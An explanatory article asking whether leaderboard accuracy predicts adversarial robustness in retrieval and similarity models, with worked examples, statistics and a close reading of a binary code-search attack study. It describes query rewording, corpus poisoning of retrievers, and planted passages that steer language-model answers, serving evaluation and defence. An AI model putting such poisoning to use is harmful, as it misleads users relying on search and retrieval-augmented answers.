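# Does top accuracy on clean data predict adversarial robustness in similarity and retrieval models?

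## How similarity and retrieval models work and how they are attacked

A similarity model scores how alike two items are, such as two photographs, two passages of text or two pieces of compiled software. A retrieval model uses these scores to search a collection and return the items that best match a query. Developers mostly compare these models by clean performance, which is how well they rank or match items that nobody has manipulated. Adversarial robustness is how well they perform when somebody crafts inputs or documents to mislead them.

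Suppose a company wants to add search to a support forum where anyone may post. Its engineers consult a public leaderboard, the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB). According to *Introducing RTEB* (2025), the announcement from its host, Hugging Face, RTEB measures retrieval accuracy on realistic material from law, health care, finance and programming. In late 2026 the engineers would find Nvidia's Nemotron models doing very well there; *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results as of 30 November. They install one. Some weeks later, a seller of dubious repair services begins posting texts designed to appear in the results whenever a customer describes a fault. The engineers can't tell from the leaderboard how often this will work, because its published design doesn't include an attacker.

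RTEB guards against a different weakness, models tuned to the public test questions, by keeping part of its data private. However, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page, which shows the scores, has temporarily dropped the private column. Even without an attacker, the best model depends on the dataset. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Spitz, 2026) compared 33 retrievers on seven datasets. NV-Embed-v2 came first on four of them, and other models came first on the rest.

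### Embeddings, scores and rankings

Most of the models at the top of such leaderboards are dense retrievers, which rank documents by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an item, and similar items should get vectors that lie close together. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an encoder network turns the query and each document into separate vectors and the system scores each pair by dot product or cosine similarity. A document's vector does not depend on the query, so the system can compute all the document vectors in advance and search for the ones nearest the query's vector when a query arrives.

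The dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors, giving a value between −1 and 1 that depends only on the angle between them. Many systems first scale every vector to length 1, which makes the two scores equal. *V2TATC* (2026) applies this scheme beyond text, using it to match air-traffic voice recordings with aircraft trajectories.

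Suppose an email filter compares each incoming message with a library of stored messages and treats it like its nearest neighbour. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but in this example each embedding has only two numbers and a vector length of 1. The incoming message is a scam with the embedding (0.8, 0.6).

| Stored email | Embedding | Score against the scam | Score after the sender rewords the scam |
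|---|---|---|---|
| A: a known scam of the same kind | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| B: a genuine invoice | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| C: a newsletter | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Email A scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and comes first, so the filter blocks the message. The margin, the gap between the correct item and its nearest wrong competitor, is 0.16. (The last column belongs to an attack described below.)

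Two measures of such rankings are common in the literature. Recall@K is the share of the correct items that appear among the top K results. Here A is the only correct item, so recall@1 is 1. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also accounts for order. It divides each correct item's relevance by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides the sum by the highest sum possible. With a single correct item, nDCG is 1 if that item is first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third. RTEB uses nDCG@10, which covers only the first ten results.

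The vectors end up in useful places through contrastive training, which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes as the dominant recipe for modern text embeddings. Developers give the network a query *q*, a matching document *d*⁺ and a number of documents that do not match, and adjust the network to reduce a loss. The most common one, InfoNCE, appears in *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) in essentially this form:

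$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\,s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{\,s(q,d_i)/\tau}}$$

*s* is the similarity score, and the sum runs over the matching document and all the others. The fraction is the matching document's share of the total, so the loss falls as that document's score rises relative to the others. The temperature τ controls how much differences in scores affect the shares. In the email example, with A as the match, τ = 1 gives A a share of 0.45 and a loss of 0.80. With τ = 0.05, the same three scores give a share of 0.96 and a loss of 0.04, so at a margin of 0.16 there is little loss left for training to reduce.

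Non-matching documents are easy to obtain. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), which established much of the standard design, pairs each question in a training batch with the passages that belong to the other questions, so a batch of 128 questions yields 16,384 question-passage pairs. Its best model also trained on one wrong passage per question found by keyword search. All of these are ordinary passages that nobody wrote to get a high score.

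### Two ways to change the top result

The scam's sender controls the query, which is the incoming message. Suppose the sender keeps the demand for money but borrows phrases from real invoices until the message's embedding is (0.96, 0.28). A human reader would still recognize the scam. The last column of the table gives the new scores. B now scores highest at 0.96, A drops to 0.80, and the filter lets the message through. The rewording turned the embedding by about 21 degrees, though anything beyond roughly 10 would have been enough to swap A and B.

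The sender can also leave the message unchanged and attack the library. If users may contribute emails marked as genuine, the sender contributes an email D with the embedding (0.71, 0.71). It scores 0.99 against the original scam and replaces A as the top match. Researchers call this corpus poisoning. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* that a small set of planted passages could appear in the results for a broad range of questions, including ones the attacker had never seen. The attacker doesn't need to change the retriever or its training data, only to add documents to the corpus, which almost anyone can do on sites like Wikipedia and Reddit.

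Both attacks work because the system compares vectors, and many texts have nearly the same vector, including texts that no reader would confuse. Training constrains the vectors of strange texts much less than those of ordinary ones, and an attacker can search the strange texts for a match.

Many uses of similarity and retrieval models give someone a motive to attack them. *On the Lack of Robustness of Binary Function Similarity Systems* (Capozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who wants to slip a function with a known vulnerability into a device's firmware, while the defender searches that firmware by comparing its functions with a reference collection. In web and product search, publishers earn more when their pages rank higher, and *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) traces academic interest in these attacks to "black-hat" search engine optimisation,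 which exploits a search engine's loopholes to raise a site's ranking. When a language model fetches documents before answering, a planted passage can steer the answer as well as the search results, as *ProGRank* (2026) notes. In face matching, the attacker may want to pass for somebody else or stay off a watch list. Place recognition locates a robot or vehicle by matching its camera view against stored pictures, so anyone who can alter the scene may be able to make it misjudge where it is.

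### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Measuring robustness requires a threat model, which specifies the attacker's aim, knowledge and means. A targeted attack aims to make an input match a particular item, while an untargeted attack only aims to stop it from matching what it should. Capozzi and colleagues define both for code. In their targeted attack, the attacker rewrites a malicious function so that a search with it returns chosen harmless functions. In their untargeted attack, the attacker rewrites a vulnerable function so that a search with it no longer returns its other versions. The rewritten function must still do the same job in both cases.

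Attackers may know everything about the target model or almost nothing. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which change would move the score most. Black-box attackers lack the parameters, but their access to the model varies widely. In Capozzi and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can submit unlimited queries and see the exact similarity score each time. Liu and colleagues describe a less direct method, in which the attacker queries the target, trains a surrogate model on the rankings it returns, attacks the surrogate and hopes that the attack also works on the target. The hardest case for the attacker is what Li and colleagues call direct transfer, in which the attacker has no contact with the target at all.

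How often attacks transfer between models depends on the field and the attacker's aim. Zhong and colleagues found that passages built against one text retriever fooled a closely related one on fewer than 0.5% of queries, and retrievers from other families on none. Li and colleagues also found direct transfer largely ineffective against newer retrievers built on large language models. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes its attack as transferable, so it remains unsettled how well attacks transfer between text retrievers. In code search, Capozzi and colleagues report that untargeted attacks carried over to other models 62% of the time on average, while targeted ones transferred poorly. This difference is plausible, because a function that has moved far from its relatives in one model's embedding space has probably moved away from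 them in another's, but moving it next to a chosen function requires knowing where the particular model places that function.

The attack budget limits how much the attacker may change. For images it is usually a cap on how far any pixel may move, so that the picture looks the same to a person. For text it may be the number of words replaced, or the number and length of planted documents. Zhong and colleagues attacked Contriever-ms, a dense retriever, on a collection of 2.6 million passages and measured the share of test questions that returned a planted passage in the top 20. The share was 0.5% with one planted passage, 52.5% with ten and 80.9% with fifty, so how robust the model appears depends heavily on how many passages the experimenter allows. Length mattered less, and making passages longer than 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) brought no further gain.

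For code, the budget is often a count of added instructions. Capozzi and colleagues reordered instructions and inserted code that never runs or whose effects the program undoes. In one set of untargeted tests with no penalty for size, the successful versions had about 246 added instructions on average. That is a lot, but they argue that size matters less for code than for images, since an altered function only has to work and look plausible to an analyst. Because "small change" has no common meaning across the three fields, their success rates can't be compared directly.

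### Why a ranking is a different target from a classifier

A classifier assigns each picture to a fixed category regardless of what other pictures exist, whereas a ranking depends on the other items in the library. The reworded scam above got through because B was close to it. If the library had also held a few known scams with similar wording, the same email with the same embedding would have had one of them as its nearest neighbour, and the filter would have blocked it.

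The choice of K also matters. If the filter uses the two nearest emails instead of one, A still ranks second for the reworded scam, so recall@2 stays at 1. Recall@2 also stays at 1 when the attacker plants email D, because D ranks first and A second. However, nDCG@2 falls from 1 to 0.63, and the attack succeeds completely under a measure that counts planted documents in the top two. Pushing A out of the top two would take a second planted email with a similar score.

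Capozzi and colleagues work out how K and the size of the collection affect attacks that alter the query. A larger K makes a targeted attack easier, because there are more places for the chosen items to land in, and an untargeted attack harder. A larger collection has the opposite effect, because the additional items can push both the attacker's chosen items and the correct ones out of the top K. Correct items can be pushed out even without an attack. Each function in their tests had four versions in the collection, and they counted how often at least one of the four was outside the top ten before any query was altered. Averaged over eight models, this happened for 35% of queries with 128 functions in the collection and 55% with 512. A raw success rate under this lenient criterion therefore includes some queries that already met it before the attack.

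A planted document faces the same competition. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), the attack was less effective in a collection of five million documents, where planted documents reached the top ten 79.3% of the time. Planting three documents per query instead of one raised the success rate. A large collection is not necessarily safe, though. Zhong and colleagues inserted the same fifty passages into several collections, and the passages reached the top 20 for every test question in a collection of 5.2 million documents, but for only 69.6% of questions in one of 8,600. The questions also differed between collections, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

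Finally, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but studies define that goal differently. In much of the work that Liu and colleagues survey, an attack succeeds if the target document moves up the ranking at all, so a rise from 900th to 850th place counts. Zhong and colleagues require at least one planted passage in the top K, as does *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), so the same rise would count as a failure.

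## What it would mean for clean accuracy to predict robustness

The engineers who run the support forum would like to install the top model on the leaderboard and assume it is also the hardest to fool. Published studies seem to disagree about whether this is safe, partly because researchers use phrases like "accuracy versus robustness" for four different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

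### Four claims

The engineers assume that the model with the best clean performance is also the most robust. The two rankings could instead be unrelated, in which case the leaderboard doesn't help in choosing a robust model. They could also be reversed, so that the top model on the leaderboard tends to be easy to attack. All three claims compare finished models that differ in many ways at once. A trade-off concerns a single kind of model. With its data and size fixed, improving either robustness or clean performance reduces the other.

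In one sentence of their abstract, Capozzi and colleagues write that top clean performance "does not necessarily relate to top robustness properties" and that this highlights "performance-robustness trade-offs". A comparison of eight different models can support the first claim but can't establish the second.

The invented figures below show why. A developer trains each of six retrieval models twice, first with the ordinary method and then with a modified one, keeping the data and model size the same. Each cell gives recall@10 on clean queries, then on attacked ones.

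| Model | Ordinary training | Modified training |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.84, 0.54 |
| Q | 0.85, 0.40 | 0.89, 0.44 |
| R | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.94, 0.34 |
| S | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.76, 0.40 |
| T | 0.85, 0.40 | 0.81, 0.50 |
| U | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.86, 0.60 |

With ordinary training, the ranking of P, Q and R by clean accuracy is the exact reverse of their ranking by robustness. The modified method improved both figures for all three, so the reversed rankings don't show that accuracy reduces robustness. R may be fragile because of its architecture or training data rather than its accuracy. Among S, T and U, the most accurate model is also the most robust, but comparing the models doesn't reveal that each lost four points of clean recall in exchange for a ten-point gain under attack.

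Testing for a trade-off therefore requires changing how a model is trained while keeping the model itself the same. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) did this for film-review classifiers under attacks that replace words. Giving the robustness objective more weight during training made accuracy under attack much higher but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. One network scored 89% on clean reviews after normal training and 81% after robust training. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust training also substantially lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers when the compared models share an architecture.

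Some theorists argue that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is avoidable. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" because the classes of images are separated from one another. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) slightly modify the definition of an adversarial perturbation and show that some classifiers are both robust and accurate under the new definition. Both arguments concern whether such models can exist, and current training methods can still fail to find them.

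### Rank correlation and the Pareto frontier

Rank correlation measures how far two orderings of the same models agree. The usual version, Spearman's, ranks *n* models by clean performance and again by robustness. If *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For P, Q and R under ordinary training, the differences are −2, 0 and 2. The squares add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1, a perfect reversal. S, T and U give +1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0. Kendall's version is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.6 means the more accurate model is also more robust in 80% of pairs.

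The engineers install only one model, and a correlation across the whole list can be a poor guide to whether the most accurate model is also the most robust. Suppose five models, listed from most to least accurate, rank 1, 5, 4, 3 and 2 for robustness. Spearman's correlation is 0, even though the most accurate model is also the most robust. If the robustness ranks are instead 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 0.9, but the most accurate model is only the second most robust.

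The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Under ordinary training, P, Q and R are all on the frontier for those three. A fourth model with recalls of 0.82 and 0.35 would not be, since Q beats it on both measures. Among S, T and U, only U is on the frontier. Choosing between models on a frontier requires further information, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that where attacks are unlikely and do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. If every error is equally harmful, R is a better choice than P as long as attackers make up less than a third of queries.

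A frontier always slopes downwards. If one of its models were both more accurate and more robust than another, the other would not be on it. This matters for reading the best-known study of the question, in which Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested 18 image classifiers. They looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. AlexNet, with 56.9% clean accuracy, needed the largest changes, and NASNet, the most accurate at 82.7%, was among the easiest to fool. They fitted this curve for the largest change to any pixel:

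$$\text{distortion} = [\,2.9\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy}) + 6.2\,]\times 10^{-2}$$

The curve gives about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet. However, Su and colleagues fitted it only to the six models on the frontier, so it could hardly have sloped the other way. A small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was among the most vulnerable models, far below the curve. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, the deeper networks were generally more accurate and also slightly more robust. More accurate models tended to be less robust across the models tested, but the exceptions within families make this weaker than the "clear trade-off" that Su and colleagues describe.

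### How much a handful of models can settle

Attacking a model takes far more computation than testing it on clean data, so most studies compare few models. If clean accuracy and robustness were unrelated, their rankings of four models would still match exactly or be exactly reversed one time in twelve. With eight models, Spearman's correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. An observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from roughly −0.3 to 0.9 among eight models, and from about 0 to 0.8 among 18. These ranges are too narrow if the models resemble one another, as in Su and colleagues' study, where the 18 classifiers came from only seven families and members of a family had similar robustness.

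Testing with a limited number of attacks also adds uncertainty. If 60 of 100 attacks succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats the general warning that small evaluations make comparisons unreliable, which applies to rankings because they are built from comparisons.

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 distinct networks in a standard collection of small image classifiers, which share a single training procedure. With that many networks, chance has almost no effect on the results. Kendall's correlation between clean and attacked accuracy still varied with the type of attack and how much the attack could change the image. Accuracy under attack also depended heavily on design, with networks of the same parameter count averaging anywhere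 from 20% to 41%.

The correlation also depends on which models are compared. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found a strong correlation between clean and attacked accuracy across many automatically designed networks, but among those with more than 85% clean accuracy, attacked accuracy still varied over 22 percentage points. The engineers are choosing among the top models, so a correlation that depends on including weak ones is of little use to them. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), which pasted disruptive patches onto photographs, found a roughly linear relation between clean and attacked accuracy, but adversarially trained models, which are built to resist attack, kept more of their accuracy than the line predicted.

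### What counts as robust

Suppose every query has one correct item. An attack cuts model V's recall from 0.90 to 0.45 and model W's from 0.40 to 0.36.

| Measure | V | W | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-attack recall | 0.45 | 0.36 | V |
| Recall lost | 0.45 | 0.04 | W |
| Attack success rate, all queries | 55% | 64% | V |
| Attack success rate, only queries that worked before | 50% | 10% | W |

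Under attack, V loses half its recall and W loses a tenth, but V's users still find the right item more often. V is also better without an attack, so it is the better choice however common attacks are. The two success rates disagree because the first counts every query that ends in failure, including those the model failed before the attack. The second covers only queries the model got right before the attack, so it equals the relative drop in recall.

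Counting queries that had already failed before the attack can make an attack look powerful when it does almost nothing. Capozzi and colleagues also attacked GEDIT, a simple method that counts the edits needed to turn one function's flow chart into another's. Under their lenient criterion, a query counts as a success for the attacker if at least one of the four correct versions is outside the top ten. For GEDIT, 84.85% of queries met this criterion before the attack and 87.96% after it. For Catalog1, another simple method, the figure fell from 64.79% to 53.52%, so the attack helped the defender on some queries. Under the strictest criterion, which requires all four versions to be outside the top ten, the attack on GEDIT raised the figure from 0% to 69.81%.

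The choice of robustness measure can even reverse the relationship between clean accuracy and robustness. In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) attacked 13 vision-language models on physical-world tasks such as driving and found that models with higher clean accuracy generally had a lower average attack success rate. That rate includes answers that were already wrong before the attack. In their figures, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and robustness is about +0.77 when robustness is measured by accuracy under attack, but about −0.88 when it is measured by percentage points of accuracy lost.

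Both the positive and the negative correlation partly follow from how robustness is measured, because a model that starts with more correct answers usually has more left after a mild attack and also has more to lose. Reporting clean and post-attack performance side by side avoids the problem. Readers can then calculate the drop, which isn't enough on its own to recover either score.

A useless search engine can look robust if we measure only the drop in score. Suppose an engine gives all of its 1,000 documents the same score and breaks ties by a fixed order, so it returns the same ten documents for every query. If there are 1,000 queries, each with a different correct document, its recall@10 is 0.01. Rewording a query never changes the result, so the drop is zero. Liu and colleagues define a retrieval model as robust if its scores on the original test data and on the altered data differ by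 no more than a chosen tolerance, so this engine counts as robust even with a tolerance of zero.

Some theorists accept this result. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) postulates that a classifier with a constant output is maximally robust, because it treats robustness and accuracy as separate objectives. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) also calls such a model "strong-robust", but adds that this does not make it a good classifier. The definition is consistent, but a designer who followed it would choose a search engine that fails to find relevant documents. Post-attack recall correctly ranks this engine last, with a score of 0.01. The engine's robustness also depends on the threat model. If ties go to the newest document, an attacker can rank first for every query by adding a document.

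### Attacks that are too strong, too weak or unequal

An attack can be so strong that all models score too low to be ranked reliably. If every model has a recall between 0.01 and 0.03 on 200 queries, the best and worst differ by at most four correct answers. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness testing, describes a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks in which the models tested performed below random guessing against the worst attack, even where the average had improved. Lowering the attack budget until the models' scores clearly differ gives a more informative comparison, as long as the smaller budget still resembles a real threat.

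Weak attacks cause the opposite problem, because they can miss changes that would fool a model. Two years before Su and colleagues' study, *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) tested eight image classifiers from families that the later study also covers, and concluded that the more accurate ones were harder to fool. In its example of a tiger shark, the attack changed no pixel by more than 1 step out of 255 to fool VGG-16, but changed pixels by up to 9 steps to fool the more accurate ResNet-152. The 2016 attacks calculated a direction once and moved the image along it until the label changed. Su and colleagues used attacks that recalculated the direction repeatedly and searched for the smallest change that worked. A network for which the initial direction is a poor guide would look robust in the earlier study and fragile in the later one. This probably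 explains part of the disagreement, though the two studies also used different images and somewhat different models.

Gradient masking is a common reason models look robust when they are not. White-box attacks usually rely on the gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would affect the model's output. If the gradient is zero or misleading, the attack can fail even when a nearby input would fool the model. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this in networks trained on voting data. The networks were so confident that computer rounding turned the gradients into exact zeros, and standard attacks failed until the researchers modified the attack's loss function. Rounding can also block a black-box attack on retrieval. If the system rounds similarity scores to one decimal place, an attacker who relies on exact scores can't make progress, but the embeddings are no more robust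 than before.

Researchers check for masking in several ways. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses a standard list: attacks with many steps should do more damage than attacks with one, white-box attacks should do more than black-box ones, damage should grow with the budget, and random sampling should not find failures that gradient-based attacks miss. *Keep It Real* (2025) used a more direct check on a defence that compresses images before classifying them. Replacing the gradient with random noise barely changed the result, which suggests that the real gradient gave the attack hardly any guidance.

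The more general remedy is adaptive evaluation, in which testers study how a particular model or defence works and design an attack for it. *Busting the Paper Ballot* notes that adaptive attacks have often broken defences that survived standard ones. Designing such attacks takes skill and time, and *Auto-ART* finds that no single procedure covers all settings, so adaptive evaluation is hard to automate for a leaderboard.

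Identical settings do not guarantee equal tests, either. In one of Su and colleagues' experiments, an attack counted as successful only if the wrong label's raw score exceeded every other label's by a fixed margin. Almost no attack on the fragile MobileNet met that condition, because raw scores cover a different range in each network. Requiring a planted document to score above 0.8 would create the same problem when comparing retrievers.

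Unequal attack budgets distort comparisons more visibly. Zhong and colleagues' attack success rate rose by 28 points when they planted fifty passages instead of ten, so a study that attacked one copy of their retriever with ten passages and another with fifty would report a 28-point gap between identical models.

The number of attempts is also part of the budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison of two attacks on a chatbot, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack kept the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one response per request. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

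### Typos and new subjects

"Robustness" also covers conditions that nobody designed to deceive a model. Liu and colleagues distinguish adversarial robustness from performance on queries and documents unlike the training data, and from the variation between ordinary queries. A retriever trained on encyclopedia questions may do badly on legal ones, or on queries full of typing errors. Leaderboards that cover many subjects and languages provide some evidence about non-adversarial robustness, so a high position suggests that a model copes with variety.

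That evidence does not apply to attackers, because they choose the worst case and can keep trying. Suppose one in a thousand small changes to a query removes the correct document from the results. A user who makes a random typo will almost never lose the document, but an attacker who can test 5,000 independent changes has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that works. Resistance to one kind of accident may not indicate resistance to another either. When Jung and colleagues added noise, blur and other common corruptions to their test images, the rankings of the 6,466 networks under different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated.

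## Binary code search: the most accurate models were among the easiest to fool

Different compilers and settings can turn the same source code into quite different machine instructions. Security analysts often have only the compiled, or binary, form of a program. To find out whether a device contains a function with a known flaw, they can search its software with a model that recognises functions compiled from the same source. Capozzi and colleagues attacked eight such models and reported recall before and after the attack, so we can check whether the more accurate models were also harder to fool.

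### The test

Capozzi and colleagues compiled eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and SQLite, with two compilers at two optimisation levels each, which gave four versions of every function. A pool of 128 functions therefore contains 32 distinct ones. For each setting they ran 1,000 queries and measured recall@10. One of the four correct answers to each query is the unaltered query function itself, so even a poor model should find a quarter of them before the attack.

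The attacker sees only similarity scores. In each round, the attack finds the instructions whose removal would change the score most, tries many harmless rewrites there, and usually keeps the one that moves the score furthest in the desired direction. It stops after 30 rounds, which took about 26 minutes per function on the three models timed.

The models process code in different ways, and several use the control-flow graph, a map of a function's blocks of instructions and the jumps between them. The table shows the results for a pool of 128. Its last column gives the average share of the target function's four versions that were in the top ten after a targeted attack. The share was about 7% before the attack.

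| Model | What it reads | Recall before | Recall after untargeted attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trex | Instructions, after pre-training on execution traces | 0.95 | 0.04 | 55% |
| SAFE | Instructions in sequence | 0.94 | 0.02 | 65% |
| GMN | Two control-flow graphs, matched block by block | 0.94 | 0.03 | 65% |
| BinFinder | Hand-picked features such as constants and library calls | 0.91 | 0.06 | 89% |
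| PalmTree | Instructions, each with a pre-trained embedding | 0.90 | 0.03 | 64% |
| jTrans | Instructions, with special treatment of jumps | 0.81 | 0.04 | 45% |
| ZEEK | Counts of short code fragments | 0.73 | 0.05 | 26% |
| Gemini | Control-flow graph with simple statistics for each block | 0.71 | 0.07 | 48% |

Capozzi and colleagues found that Gemini and ZEEK had some of the lowest recall before the attack and some of the highest after it. GMN, SAFE and Trex did very well on clean data but had lower recall after the attack. The researchers conclude that models with better clean recall "often exhibit lower Recall post attack".

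### How strong the reversal is

Spearman's rank correlation between the two recall columns is −0.60. That fits their description, but with eight models a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the two rankings were unrelated. For a pool of 512 it weakens to −0.30 (p ≈ 0.48). For a pool of 32 it is −0.72, just short of the 0.74 needed for significance. (For the pool of 1,000 their table gives ZEEK a clean recall@10 of zero, which looks like an error, since the query itself is in the pool.)

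More importantly, none of these models still works after the attack. Ranking the pool of 128 functions at random would put each correct version in the top ten 10/128 of the time, for a recall of about 0.08. All eight models did worse. Gemini's recall of 0.07 is more than three times SAFE's 0.02, but an analyst could not use either model. In the smallest pool, recall varies more, from 0.07 for SAFE to 0.33 for ZEEK, but random ranking would score 0.31. There, the attack reduced ZEEK and jTrans to about chance and the other six models to below it.

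The targeted results support the reversal better, although Capozzi and colleagues base their conclusion on the untargeted ones. Targeted success ranges from 26% to 89%, so the models are not bunched at the bottom. The more accurate models were generally easier to steer towards a chosen function, with a correlation of 0.61 between clean recall and targeted success. In the pool of 512, the correlation rises to 0.76, which is just significant. It is one of several correlations from the same eight models, so it isn't very surprising that one reached significance. It is still the best evidence in the study that the more accurate models were less robust.

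### What happens when changes have a cost

In the results above, the attacker could add unlimited code, and successful untargeted attacks more than tripled the length of a typical function. Capozzi and colleagues also ran the attack with a size penalty, subtracting λ times the relative change in length from the attacker's objective. When λ is 0.3, adding ten instructions to a function of 100 lowers the objective by 0.03, so the addition helps only if it moves the similarity score by more than that.

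With λ = 0.3, average recall in the pool of 128 fell only from 0.86 to 0.79, and the reversal disappeared. Trex, the most accurate model, kept the highest recall, at 0.92. ZEEK and Gemini had the lowest, at 0.61 and 0.65. The correlation between recall before and after the attack was +0.81 in the pool of 128 and +0.83 in the pool of 512.

These positive correlations arise mostly because the attack is weak, so models with higher clean recall tend to keep higher recall under attack. The number of points lost is almost unrelated to clean recall (correlation about −0.1). GMN lost 14 points and Trex lost 3, although their clean recall was almost the same.

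For Gemini, SAFE and jTrans, Capozzi and colleagues also tried a much smaller penalty, λ = 0.01.

| Penalty λ | Gemini | SAFE | jTrans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

SAFE is the most robust of the three models under the large penalty, jTrans under the small one, and Gemini under no penalty. The small penalty is probably the most informative setting, since the attack does serious damage but jTrans and Gemini still perform well above chance. SAFE, the most accurate of the three, collapsed in that setting. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but SAFE's collapse is harder to dismiss than the differences between 0.02 and 0.07.

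Penalizing each added instruction also lets the size of the attack vary between models, because the attacker adds more instructions when each one moves the score further. With λ = 0.01, successful attacks added about 45 instructions against SAFE, 24 against Gemini and 18 against jTrans. (These counts include every attack that left at least one correct version outside the top ten.) SAFE's collapse therefore partly reflects a larger attack. With λ = 0.3, successful attacks on BinFinder added fewer than six instructions on average, which may be why its recall fell by only one point. Separating a model's vulnerability from the size of the attack would require running the attack with the same number of added instructions for every model.

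### The order changes with the attacker

BinFinder was by far the easiest model to attack with a chosen target, but the hardest to fool when Capozzi and colleagues tested each model on functions altered to fool the others. Untargeted attacks built for other models pushed only 23% of BinFinder's correct answers out of the top ten, compared with 61% to 83% for the rest. ZEEK, which resisted targeted attacks best, was the most vulnerable to these transferred attacks, at 83%.

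Capozzi and colleagues suggest that an altered function must have unusual features to fool BinFinder, and that attacks on other models don't produce them. An attacker who can query BinFinder can find those features, but one who prepares the attack on another model probably won't.

As a control, they also applied the same kinds of rewrites at random, without consulting any model. The next table compares five attackers, all with a pool of 128. A positive correlation means that models with higher clean recall were more robust.

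| Attacker | Correlation of clean recall with robustness | Most robust | Least robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, any number of changes | −0.60 | Gemini | SAFE |
| Targeted, any number of changes | −0.61 | ZEEK | BinFinder |
| Untargeted, with λ = 0.3 | +0.81 | Trex | ZEEK |
| Untargeted, built for another model | +0.25 | BinFinder | ZEEK |
| Random changes | +0.66 | BinFinder | ZEEK |

Only the correlation of 0.81 is statistically significant, and its sign is the opposite of the one the study is known for. Still, the signs form a plausible pattern. The more accurate models were more robust to random changes, as one might expect of models trained to ignore differences between compilers. They did worse against an attacker who could query them freely and add as much code as necessary. An analyst worried about ordinary obfuscation therefore has some reason to prefer an accurate model,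 but could not rely on it against an attacker with access to the same search tool.

Measured robustness also depends on the kind of rewrite the attack uses. In a further test on Gemini, SAFE and jTrans, Capozzi and colleagues allowed only one kind at a time. All three models looked robust when the attack could only reorder instructions. Gemini's recall did not change, because it counts the instructions in each block and ignores their order. With reordering alone, SAFE's recall was 0.93, but inserting short pieces of code reduced it to 0.01.

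### Three methods without machine learning

Capozzi and colleagues also attacked three simpler methods in the pool of 128: GEDIT, the edit-counting method; GSIZE, which compares functions by their number of blocks; and Catalog1, a fuzzy hash. A fuzzy hash is a short signature designed so that similar files get similar signatures. Catalog1 breaks each function into overlapping four-byte sequences and estimates what fraction of them two functions share.

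| Method | Recall before | Recall after untargeted attack | Targeted success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSIZE | 0.58 | 0.17 | 8%, 27% |
| GEDIT | 0.49 | 0.18 | 17%, 19% |
| Catalog1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 22%, 43% |

Catalog1 was almost as accurate as Gemini on clean data and kept most of its recall under attack, while Gemini lost nine tenths of its recall. Even GSIZE and GEDIT ranked above all eight learned models after the attack. Including these three simple methods makes the rank correlation between recall before and after the attack −0.82 across eleven methods, well beyond what chance would explain. However, the simple and learned methods are very different, and the simple ones rank as more robust partly because of what the attack could and couldn't do.

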